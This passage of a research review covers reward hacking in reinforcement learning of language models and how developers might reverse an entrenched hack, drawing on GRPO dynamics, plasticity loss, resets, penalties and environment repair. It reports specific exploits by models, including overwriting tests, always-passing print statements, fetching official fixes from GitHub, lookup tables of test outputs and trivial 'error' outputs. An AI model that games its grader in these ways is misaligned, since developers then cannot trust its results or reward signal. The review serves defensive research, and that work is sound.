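The scripted player in the games switched to the hammer with exactly these probabilities, and the models learned to do the same. GRPO then moved the models' probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent. The probability of switching fell from 22 to 10 percent after one failure, when it was too early to switch, and rose from 56 to 77 percent after two. For locks that changed 30 percent of the time, switching was already right after one failure, and the probability of doing so rose from 67 to 84 percent. Training did not simply strengthen the habit of using the key, even though the key earned most of the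 reward overall.

The result changed when the researchers made early switching rare in the games. When the model switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when it switched in at most one of every 232. Training cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning reward in the games where it worked.

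In runs near the boundary, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine obstacle-tool pairs or for none. Of 210 runs, it learned to switch for none in 138, all nine in 53, and only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of changing tools after failure.

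The best predictor of whether the model learned to switch was the expected number of groups, over a whole run, in which at least one attempt switched and won. This number was calculated from the model before reinforcement learning. The chance of learning to switch was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80.

If the patched coding run above needed 35 groups, collecting them would take about 28 steps at an honest share of 1 percent and about 270 steps at 0.1 percent, assuming the share stayed constant. These step counts are only illustrations, because the figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changed with the training recipe. A patched hack should also be easier to displace than the key, because it no longer earns any reward. However, dividing the advantage by the group's spread, which gives a lone success its advantage of 2.6,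 raised the number of groups needed by about half, so a large advantage on the first success does not guarantee a fast recovery.

### Narrowing before and during training

A model's outputs may already vary little when reinforcement learning begins. Entropy is a common measure of this variation. For the next token, it is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

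Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same 5,000 problems, then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO. Longer fine-tuning raised the success rate of single attempts from 15.1 to 18.7 percent but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. GRPO reversed the ranking. The least fine-tuned version peaked at solving 80.6 percent of test problems within ten attempts, and the most fine-tuned at only 48.1 percent. Before GRPO, all the versions could solve about 90 to 93 percent of the problems within 64 attempts, so their ability was similar, but some produced correct solutions too unreliably for GRPO to reinforce them.

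In the most fine-tuned version, single-attempt success fell to 2 percent by step 200. At that rate, the formula predicts that 85 percent of groups have no signal. The missing signal explains why the model got stuck better than it explains why the model declined, since about half of its groups should still have had a signal at step 50. A DeepSeek model that started with success rates of 35 to 41 percent did not show this reversal.

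Higher entropy alone did not help. The researchers retrained the weakest version with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all tokens. Before GRPO, it succeeded on 60 percent of single attempts, but afterwards its success rate peaked at only 21.4 percent, even with ten attempts. Label smoothing had made arbitrary tokens more likely instead of plausible alternative solutions. A KL penalty, tested at one strength, also lowered the peak.

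Reinforcement learning can narrow the policy further. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* defines a strategy as a set of rollouts that respond similarly to updates, which is roughly a solution method in mathematics. Under its assumptions about learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two variants eventually put nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. The paper also derives a minimum number of strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy on varied problems. In its experiments, accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. Fixed penalties for drifting from a reference model did not reliably prevent this, because a large enough gap in reward outweighs them.

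A reward hack could narrow the policy without such a drop. The minimum is based on the assumption that an answer to one problem rarely fits another, but a line that overwrites the test passes on every problem. The model can therefore use that one strategy everywhere while its proxy reward stays high. The paper proposes an early-warning index that does not depend on accuracy. The index compares the directions in which the rollouts in a group would push the model's outputs. It is near 1 when the directions are unrelated and rises as they become more alike. In the paper's runs, the index rose before accuracy fell, but nobody tested it on hacks.

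*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that cautious training before reinforcement learning makes hacking worse, as might be expected if narrow policies are easier to trap. The team trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers at three levels of conservatism, which is how strongly the method holds the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version against learned reward models and measured how far the proxy reward outpaced accuracy on school mathematics. The accumulated damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the highest figure for the most conservative version.

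This result is weak evidence for the paper's explanation that conservatism lowers entropy. The three versions began with almost the same entropy, 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one gained entropy during the later training. The proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with conservatism, the opposite of the paper's claim. With only three settings, the damage would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The result is a reason to test a conservative starting model instead of assuming it is safe, but it does not show that low entropy causes hacking.

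### Giving the model part of the solution

Several methods may bring back honest attempts. Most come from work on problems too hard for the model, and a few come from runs in which a hack was still spreading. None of the experiments described below began with a hack already dominant, so expecting these methods to work after a patch is an extrapolation.

Qu and colleagues add the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt and instruct the model to continue from it. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once, then train on equal numbers of prompts with and without that opening. The model still generates its own rollouts, so training remains on-policy.

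The researchers tested this on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts at each. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 32.9 percent of the problems within 16 attempts. Adding hints during training raised this to 42.5 percent, measured without hints. The model seems to carry the skill over to problems without hints by restating and revisiting parts of the hint as it reasons. When the researchers told it to continue without repeating anything, it did better with hints and worse without them.

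Once the developer has closed the loophole, the hint could be the first lines of a correct program. The loophole has to be closed first because a model with half a program in its prompt can still overwrite the test. This kind of hint also requires trusted solutions for at least some of the problems. The model might learn to work honestly only when a hint is present, so the developer should measure recovery on prompts without one.

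Naming a method is a lighter form of hint. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* gives the model four methods per problem and adds a term that stops any of them from growing much faster than the others. With both changes, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3 percent both with GRPO and with the named methods alone. The balancing term works on rollouts that the grader accepts, so if a loophole is open, it could protect a hack as one more successful method.

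### Honest demonstrations

Fine-tuning on correct solutions restores honest behaviour directly, but it can leave the model worse at the task. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on full human solutions to the hard problems, it succeeded on 2.0 percent of single attempts, compared with 13.6 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on solutions the model had completed from a hint gave 5.1 percent. When they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the model solved hardly any more problems than with reinforcement learning alone. The human solutions were written in a style unfamiliar to the model. Training on them for long made the model memorise them and give less varied answers, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

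Demonstrations may not have to teach a hacking model as much, because it can often still solve the problem honestly and only has to start doing so. Honest rollouts saved before the hack became dominant would suit it better than human solutions, since they are in its own style. Aphale and Liu's results are a reason to keep the fine-tuning short and to check afterwards how varied the model's answers are.

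### Rewarding variety

An entropy bonus rewards a model for being uncertain. Verma tried one when entropy was collapsing and found no setting that kept entropy stable. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one taught the model to produce noise because the bonus rewarded uncertainty itself. Qu and colleagues also saw entropy grow out of control when they added a bonus, and the model solved no more hard problems than it did without one.

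*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of training in which a model earns reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. An entropy bonus prevents collapse only if its strength is within a certain range, which was 0.363 to 0.546 in an example with ten possible answers. Raising the sampling temperature does not prevent collapse and changes only how fast it happens. When training used the same temperature for sampling and for its updates, going from 1 to 2 cut the time to near-total collapse from 950 steps to 100. A higher temperature may still show an investigator more of what the model can do.

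The closest test on reward hacking had a similar result. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in gridworlds, small games designed to expose safety problems. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the move to an exploit but did not prevent it. Entropy bonuses did not solve the problem either, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the outputs incoherent.

Models can also hack a bonus for varied answers, especially on hard problems where variety is easier to produce than a correct solution. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) therefore restricts this bonus to correct answers. In a hacking run, the check for correctness would have to be stricter than the grader the model has already exploited.

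### More rollouts and larger groups

A larger group is more likely to contain a success. When the honest share is 0.1 percent, raising the group size from 8 to 64 raises the share of groups with a signal from 0.4 to 3.1 percent. But if the step still has 256 rollouts, it has 4 groups instead of 32, and the expected number of useful groups per step stays at about 0.13. When the honest share is this low, larger groups help only if the developer also runs more rollouts per step.

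Larger groups can do harm on a fixed budget. In the games with the key and the hammer, nine in ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, three in ten with groups of 64, and one in ten with groups of 256. A second success in the same group added little, so it was better to spread successes across groups. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) likewise found that groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones in classical reinforcement learning tasks.

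With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned at the original budget. Repeating problems also helped. With the number of groups fixed, all 10 runs succeeded when each problem appeared 32 times, compared with 6 of 10 when each appeared once. Splitting the budget into eight fresh starts reduced the successes from 9 of 10 to 3 of 10. This is not evidence against returning to a checkpoint from before a hack took over, because honest attempts are already more common there.

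Sampling more widely can also uncover new hacks. In SimHack's runs, hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt. If the patched environment has a second loophole that is easier to find than an honest solution, extra sampling will probably uncover the loophole first.

### Easier problems

Easier problems raise the success rate of the honest attempts that the model still makes. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) show how much that success rate can matter. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with a test function that the models could rewrite. In many early rollouts the models did rewrite it, but their own programs failed the new tests. Within about ten steps both models switched to trying to solve the problems honestly. They solved few of the medium and hard ones, and after about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests,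 this time with print statements that always passed. The same sequence occurred with all five random seeds.

With easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. To test whether the amount of honest reward explained these results, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

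This is evidence for prevention, since neither model had a successful hack to unlearn when it started solving problems honestly. Easier problems do little for a model that rarely tries the honest solution. When only 0.1 percent of its attempts are honest, raising the success rate of those attempts from 50 to 90 percent increases the share of useful groups only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

Adding easy problems to training can also reduce success on hard ones. When Qu and colleagues added about 1,000 easy problems to their 256 hard ones, the success rate on single attempts at the hard problems was 2.2 percent, compared with 13.6 percent without the easy ones. Hints raised it to 14.0 percent. An earlier version, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, reports that the model in an ordinary run first solved more problems, but later failed on some that the original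 model could solve.

Training on easy problems may work better after a hack is patched than it did for teaching hard mathematics. Simple exercises cannot teach a model a difficult proof technique, but they might teach it to write a program instead of editing the test, much as the small models learned to change tools on every obstacle at once. A developer could start the patched run on problems that the model solves reliably when told to work honestly, then add harder ones as the share of honest attempts rises. Because hacking returned in Wu and Tang's runs, the developer should probably add harder problems slowly and watch for new exploits whenever honest successes become rare.

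## Checking whether the network can still learn

Bringing back honest attempts helps only if the network can still learn from them. A model might sample a correct solution, earn the reward for it and still change very little, because earlier training has left its weights hard to change. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in game-playing agents and simulated robots. They distinguish plasticity loss, a general decline in the ability to learn, from primacy bias, in which overfitting to the earliest experience impairs later learning. If either one is making a hack persist, the developer may need to fix the reward and also perform a reset, which re-initialises some or all of the weights during training.

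### Too much training on too little data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case of heavy early training in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic, a method that learns from a replay buffer. Normally the agent makes one update for each new step in the environment. One copy of the agent instead collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

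No practical run would train so long on 100 data points, but the agent also performed poorly with a steady nine updates per step. It might have failed either to collect useful experience or to learn from it. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues gave the failing agent's replay buffer to a freshly initialised copy with the same settings. The copy improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough.

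The same failure occurred in a pole-balancing task with rare rewards. About 2 percent of one agent's stored attempts reached the goal, yet the agent made no progress, while an agent with periodic resets learned the task almost perfectly. An investigator can similarly check whether a hacked language model's training run produced honest successes that the model failed to learn from.

### What resets achieved

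The remedy in Nikishin and colleagues' paper is to re-initialise part of the network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tried it with three methods:

| Method and tasks | Weights reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots with sensor readings | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
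| DrQ, simulated robots with camera images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

With the best settings found for each, agents with resets scored 26 to 34 percent higher than agents without them. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results. The gains were larger when the agent reused its data more heavily, and with 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. Resets made little difference on a task that the agent already learned reliably without them.

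The method discards what the network has learned but keeps the experience in its buffer. Performance dropped after each reset, but in the SAC runs it usually recovered within a few thousand steps because the agent could relearn from that buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer hurt performance badly.

### Three signs of plasticity loss, and how to measure them

**Inactive units.** A unit is one of the small computing elements that make up a layer, and its activation is its output. A common measure, which *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) applies to language-model fine-tuning, compares each unit with the rest of its layer:

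$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. For example, if the units in a layer have an average activation of 0.4 and one unit averages 0.008, that unit's score is 0.02, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.025.

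A unit with a low output may still be learning. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such a unit has lost plasticity only if its gradient is also zero, so that training can no longer change it.

**Shrinking rank.** To measure rank, researchers run many inputs through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer. They count how many independent directions account for nearly all the variation. A low rank means the network represents different inputs in much the same way.

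The measured rank depends on how rank is defined. Suppose the strengths of four directions, known as singular values, are 10, 8, 1 and 0.5. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) counts the directions needed to cover 99 percent of the sum of squares, which gives a rank of 2. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same threshold to the plain sum, which gives a rank of 4.

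Rank can also be high in an unhealthy network. *PRIME* (2026) trained controllers for communication drones. With the standard method, 40 to 45 percent of the network's units were dormant, yet its rank was 9 to 10, compared with 7 for the improved method. The paper attributes the higher rank to noise from the dormant units.

Researchers usually measure weight growth by the average absolute weight and the distance from the starting weights. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that larger weights and more dead units were associated with worse learning later. In a statistical model that included all the paper's measures, weight size still predicted performance on training tasks, but the number of dead units did not. On test tasks, only the number of dead units predicted performance.

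These signs are correlated with plasticity loss, but researchers do not know which of them cause it. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists basic open questions about the direction of cause and effect. *AltNet* (2025) points out that plasticity loss is hard to detect directly when its cause is unknown.

A more direct approach is to give the network something new to learn. Moalla and colleagues copy a checkpoint, train the copy for a fixed number of updates to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error. They call an increase in this error "capacity loss". The target is unrelated to the original task, so the measure does not depend on how well the agent explores.

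### Evidence from on-policy training

Nikishin and colleagues' agents kept training on old experience, so their results might not apply to on-policy methods. However, other researchers have found that early training has lasting effects even without a replay buffer.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first studied the effect in image classification, where they could control the data. They trained networks for 2,500 passes through a dataset. For the first 1,000 passes, they either left out or mislabelled many of the images and gradually corrected this, then used normal data for the rest. Accuracy on the training images recovered almost completely, but accuracy on new images stayed clearly lower.

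Igl and colleagues then varied how useful the early training was. Features that supported only about 30 percent accuracy on the final task did little lasting harm, while features that supported about 60 percent did much more. They suggest that a network keeps using old features that work fairly well instead of learning better ones. Networks recovered well from nearly useless features, which also suggests that dead units were not the main cause.

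Something similar could happen with a hack. Features that help a model find and rewrite a test help it earn reward, so later training might build on them instead of on features for solving the problem. But Igl and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, not which of two rewarded behaviours a network chose.

Dohare and colleagues showed that an on-policy agent can lose what it has learned even when its task stays the same. They used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, the rank of its representations had fallen, and its weights had grown.

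The team prevented this with continual backpropagation, which re-initialises a tiny share of the least-used units during training. Together with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps.

Moalla and colleagues found similar damage in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Rank fell in five of the games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups, which tested each task with two types of unit. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. More passes over each batch of rollouts made the damage appear sooner.

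The collapsed agents chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. A model with an entrenched hack has not collapsed in this way, because it has to adapt its output to write working exploits for many different problems. High entropy combined with failing rollouts may indicate this kind of collapse.

### Which remedies worked on-policy

Juliani and Ash compared remedies directly, using PPO agents that collected jewels in small mazes. They trained each agent for ten rounds and changed the task between rounds by shuffling the input, replacing the mazes with new ones or adding new mazes to the old. Replacing the mazes reduced later performance even though the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones.

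Resetting the final layer, which had helped the Atari agents with a replay buffer, failed under all three kinds of change. Plasticity injection, which freezes the old final layer and adds new trainable weights, did worse than no intervention. The methods that worked best kept all the weights small or close to their initial values. One of them, shrink and perturb, mixes the current weights $\theta$ with newly drawn random weights:

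$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

Juliani and Ash applied it either between rounds, with α at 0.5, or after every update, with 1 − α at one millionth. The per-update version generalised best, especially with layer normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range. At that setting, weights that training never renews shrink by about 63 percent over a million updates, but by only 0.1 percent over the 1,000 updates of a typical language-model run, so a developer could not simply copy the setting.

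### What is known about language models

These agents were small networks that started from random weights, whereas language models are extensively pretrained before reinforcement learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not settled whether GPT-style models lose plasticity over many tasks of realistic text. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds that smaller models are more vulnerable to primacy bias, so experiments on models with a few billion parameters may overstate the problem for the largest ones.

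In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the closest language-model version of the four-legged robot experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They updated one copy 200 times on a single small batch before training it on the rest of the data, and its mathematics performance did not recover.

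That experiment heavily reused a fixed batch, which the researchers distinguish from strictly on-policy training. It is more relevant to a hack seeded by long fine-tuning than to one found during reinforcement learning.

They also found that during ordinary DPO, the share of dormant units in the Llama model rose from 7 to 59 percent over 200 steps. In a Qwen model, it rose from 15 to 44 percent, fell to 23, rose to 36 and ended at 26, all without a reset. A high dormant share at one checkpoint therefore doesn't prove permanent damage.

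*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often improve little during reinforcement learning after excessive fine-tuning, and attributes this to plasticity loss. The models were overconfident about the next token, and small changes to their weights could sharply change their performance, which makes training harder. But overconfidence also makes rollouts less varied, and Aphale and Liu attributed a similar failure to a lack of successful rollouts. The two causes may be connected, since *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the randomness of a PPO policy affects measures of its plasticity.

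Reinforcement learning seems to change a language model's internal representations very little. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested whether a trained model's outputs could be predicted by assuming that each weight change had the same effect as it would have had at the start of training. The approximation worked well for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13 between predicted and actual outputs. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the divergences were about 13 and 18. The models were public checkpoints with different amounts of training, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

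Nguyen and colleagues attribute primacy bias to early experience in pretraining rather than in the first steps of reinforcement learning. They argue that a model relies on the features it already has and so improves mainly on problems it already handles well. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on easy and hard mathematics problems, it improved clearly on the easy ones and barely on the hard ones.

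Rare success could produce the same pattern, because an on-policy method has few correct rollouts to reinforce on hard problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers a related explanation, that on-policy sampling disproportionately reinforces the problems a model can solve at first, and that this learning interferes with solving others.

The model could also still learn. As Nguyen and colleagues kept training it on hard problems, it solved steadily more test problems that the original model had never solved in 128 attempts, but it stopped solving some easier ones.

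### How far this explains entrenched hacks

General plasticity loss is unlikely to be the main cause of most of the entrenched hacks described so far, because models that hack often keep learning other things. Lyu and colleagues saw one hack replace another, Wu and Tang's models switched to honest programming and back, and Barzdukas and colleagues' Gemma model dropped its dominant policy once that policy stopped earning reward.

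The amount of training also differs greatly. Juliani and Ash's agents trained for ten rounds of 20,000 iterations each, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues write that plasticity loss may not occur when a network learns only a few tasks.

Reward hacking can also persist without any damage to the network. A common hack can persist for a long time in the softmax model, even though that model has no units that could go dormant and no representations that could lose rank.

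A narrower effect is more plausible. Long fine-tuning on examples that include hacks, or many updates on each batch, could make some features hard to replace without damaging the whole network. No published experiment appears to have used resets on an entrenched hack in a language model, so any link between these hacks and primacy bias or plasticity loss is still inferred from other settings.

### Why resets transfer badly

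Nikishin and colleagues' agents could relearn from their replay buffer after a reset, but an on-policy language model would have to generate new successes with its damaged network. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a randomly reset output layer would give every token roughly the same probability. Its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be less than one in $10^{51}$. Every rollout would fail, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

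Saving the old rollouts would not solve this in a hacked run. Most of them would be hacks with high recorded rewards, so a reset model would learn the hack again. The developer would first have to rescore them with a corrected grader, and even then training on them would be off-policy.

Even a reset that worked perfectly would not change what the environment rewards. If the loophole is still open, the model can find the hack again, and the reset might only delay the hacking.

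Igl and colleagues developed a reset that needs no replay buffer. They periodically train a freshly initialised network to imitate the current policy, then continue PPO with the new network. This improved performance in mazes and several video games. If the current policy hacks its reward, however, the new network would learn to do the same. Continual backpropagation would also leave the hack in place, because it sets a new unit's outgoing weights to zero so that replacing the unit disturbs existing behaviour as little as possible. The new unit may still help the network learn something else later.

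For language models, a more practical option is to move the weights part of the way back to where training began. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a version of shrink and perturb that replaces the random weights with those of the initial model. They moved certain weights in the attention layers halfway back before each of three rounds of training on a batch. With one preference method, SimPO, the Llama model averaged 29.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.6 for SimPO alone.

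This procedure combined the resets with a different mix of data and an added fine-tuning objective. In a comparison using DPO, a stronger KL penalty alone raised the Llama model's average from 26.1 to 27.5, while the full procedure raised it to 28.4. Some of the gain may therefore have come from keeping the model near its starting point rather than from restored plasticity.

Extending the partial reset from the chosen weights to all layers removed most of the benefit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 43.0 percent to 37.8 percent, close to the original model's 37.7 percent.

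In a hacked run, this kind of partial reset would weaken whatever the model had learned since the starting point, including the hack. But if the hack came from the fine-tuning data, the starting weights would already contain its seed.

### Separating lost plasticity from missing exploration

An ordinary evaluation cannot distinguish these causes because it measures only a model's current behavior. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) defines plasticity as how quickly a model learns from further training. Investigators can measure this by training two checkpoints on the same honest examples, the hacked one and one saved before the hack took over. Supervised training supplies the correct answers, so neither model has to find them.

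The two-action softmax model shows why this works. Rarity keeps updates to an honest solution small in reinforcement learning, but in supervised training the honest answer appears in every example. If $e$ is its starting probability, following the gradient of its log-probability makes it as likely as the hack after

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{1-e}{e} + 1 - \frac{e}{1-e}\right]$$

The table compares this with recovery by reinforcement learning after the loophole closes:

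| Honest share at the start | Time with reinforcement learning | Time with honest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 4.0 |

The rarer solution takes about 40 times as long to recover with reinforcement learning, but only about twice as long with honest examples. A real network will not match these figures exactly, but they show that a hacked copy can learn somewhat more slowly without having lost any plasticity.

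To allow for this, the investigator should also train both copies on an unrelated task that neither has learned, such as an invented code for replacing digits. This is a language-model counterpart to the test of fitting a random network. A third copy should come from a run of the same length in which the loophole was closed from the start. Without it, the investigator could mistake an effect of long training for an effect of the hack.

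| Hacked copy on honest examples | Hacked copy on the unrelated task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as fast as the earlier copy | As fast as the earlier copy | The network can learn, so missing honest attempts or the reward is the more likely problem |
| Much slower | As fast as the earlier copy | The difficulty is specific to the hack, perhaps because of reused features |
| Much slower | Slower than both other copies | The hacked run has reduced plasticity more generally |
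| Much slower | Slower than the earlier copy, but similar to the copy from the clean run | Long training has reduced plasticity, with or without the hack |

The investigator should clear the optimizer's stored averages, then train all copies on the same examples in the same order. Each comparison should be repeated with several random seeds and several learning rates, since the best rate for the earlier checkpoint may be wrong for the hacked one. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* points out that if two copies have learned from different answers, their weights will differ too, and this alone should make them learn somewhat differently afterwards.

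The main result should be the number of updates each copy needs to reach a given honest success rate on new problems with the loophole closed. Loss on the training examples is not enough, because Igl and colleagues' networks recovered on their training images but not on new ones. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes the ability to fit new data from the ability to generalise.

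A second test uses the run's own logs and is modelled on the experiment with the failing robot's replay buffer. The investigator collects the honest successes that the model produced after hacking took over, checks them against the true reward, and trains the earlier checkpoint on them. If the earlier checkpoint learns quickly and the hacked one does not, the run had useful data that the hacked network could not use well. If the logs contain hardly any honest successes, too little exploration is enough to explain the lack of progress.

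If the tests point to plasticity loss, the developer should close the loophole before trying to restore plasticity. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting with general measures such as layer normalisation, then trying soft resets, which change the weights only partly. Most language models already include some form of normalisation, so the developer is more likely to need a partial reset towards clean starting weights, unless returning to an earlier checkpoint is simpler. The developer can then repeat the speed test to check whether the network has regained its ability to learn, and count hacks separately, because a network that learns faster may also learn the next hack faster.

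## Removing the payoff: closed loopholes, penalties and monitors

Most teams respond to a reward hack by changing what training rewards. They can repair the environment so that the hack no longer works, subtract reward from rollouts that a monitor flags as hacks, or drop those rollouts from the update. A monitor is any program, classifier or second model that labels hacks. Each can keep a rare hack from spreading, and most of the published evidence comes from runs where the hack was still rare. The options behave quite differently once the hack makes up most of every group of rollouts.

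### What each option does to an update

Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and GRPO compares rollouts in groups of eight. Group A has five hacks, one honest success and two honest failures. Group B has seven hacks and one honest failure. The table gives the advantages in each group, assuming the monitor finds every hack.

| Treatment of hacks | Group A: hack / success / failure | Group B: hack / failure |
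|---|---|---|
| None (hack earns 1) | 0.58 / 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| Penalty of 0.5 (hack earns 0.5) | 0.21 / 1.88 / −1.46 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| Repaired environment (hack earns 0) | −0.38 / 2.65 / −0.38 | 0 / 0 |
| Penalty of 2 (hack earns −1) | −0.71 / 2.12 / 0.71 | −0.38 / 2.65 |
| Hacks dropped | no update / 1.41 / −0.71 | no update |

A penalty of 0.5 increases reinforcement of the honest success relative to the hack, but GRPO still reinforces the hack in both groups. The penalty has no effect in group B because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels the reduction in reward.

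Closing the loophole gives the hack the same reward as a failure. The update then discourages the hack only in groups that contain an honest success. Group B has no training signal after the patch, and groups like it can stall a run. A penalty of 2 makes the hack score lower than a failure, so the model can move away from hacking before it has solved anything. The penalty also reinforces honest failures, which is a risk if it dominates the reward.

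Dropping the hacks never directly penalizes them. In the softmax model, the hack's score stays the same, and its share falls only as the honest solution's score rises. If a policy hacks on 90 percent of its attempts and solves the task on the other 10 percent, dropping the hacks leaves a group of rollouts that all have the same reward, so the update changes nothing and the policy keeps hacking at the same rate.

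### Repairing the environment

Closing a loophole properly requires no monitor, because the hack then fails whether or not anyone recognises it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success stayed at about 83 percent. Protecting the grader helped most, followed by restricting access to files. The tested models had already finished training, so they could not learn a way around the repairs, which a model still in training might do.

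Repairing a live run is harder. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as teams of agents in 147 environments. They merged 305 fixes during the run. Every one to three days, they searched at least ten thousand sessions for signs of trouble, such as agents reading grader files or many sessions getting exactly the same score.

In one set of programming tasks, agents could find the official fix in the repository's history. The team removed that history, but 24 of the 66 sessions in a later audit had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Because the tasks had to download other software, the team could not cut off the network entirely, so it wrote rules for which addresses each environment could reach.

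In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. One agent instead stored the correct outputs for the public test programs in a table. The grader used altered copies of those programs, but the alterations only renamed identifiers and changed spacing. The table lookup ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest compiler. Rewriting the test programs' code, for example by re-encoding constants, raised the table's miss rate from 0 to 98.6 percent. Zarov and colleagues consider freshly generated programs the complete fix, since agents cannot store their outputs in advance.

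Models can exploit some loopholes without tampering. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. The team mainly addressed such cases by giving credit only for doing better than chance. It also recommends checking that trivial programs, such as one that always fails, score about zero.

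Developers can also look for loopholes before training. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had a hacking agent probe the environments, repaired what it found, and repeated the process until it found no working exploit. A similar loop in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62 percent to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50 to 39 percent on Terminal Bench.

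A repair can also do harm. If the new grader gives correct work a zero, training discourages that work, so known honest solutions should go through the grader before the run resumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards on newly initialised policies, which leaves open whether a policy that already hacks would recover. In its glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair.

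### Patches that leave the flaw in place

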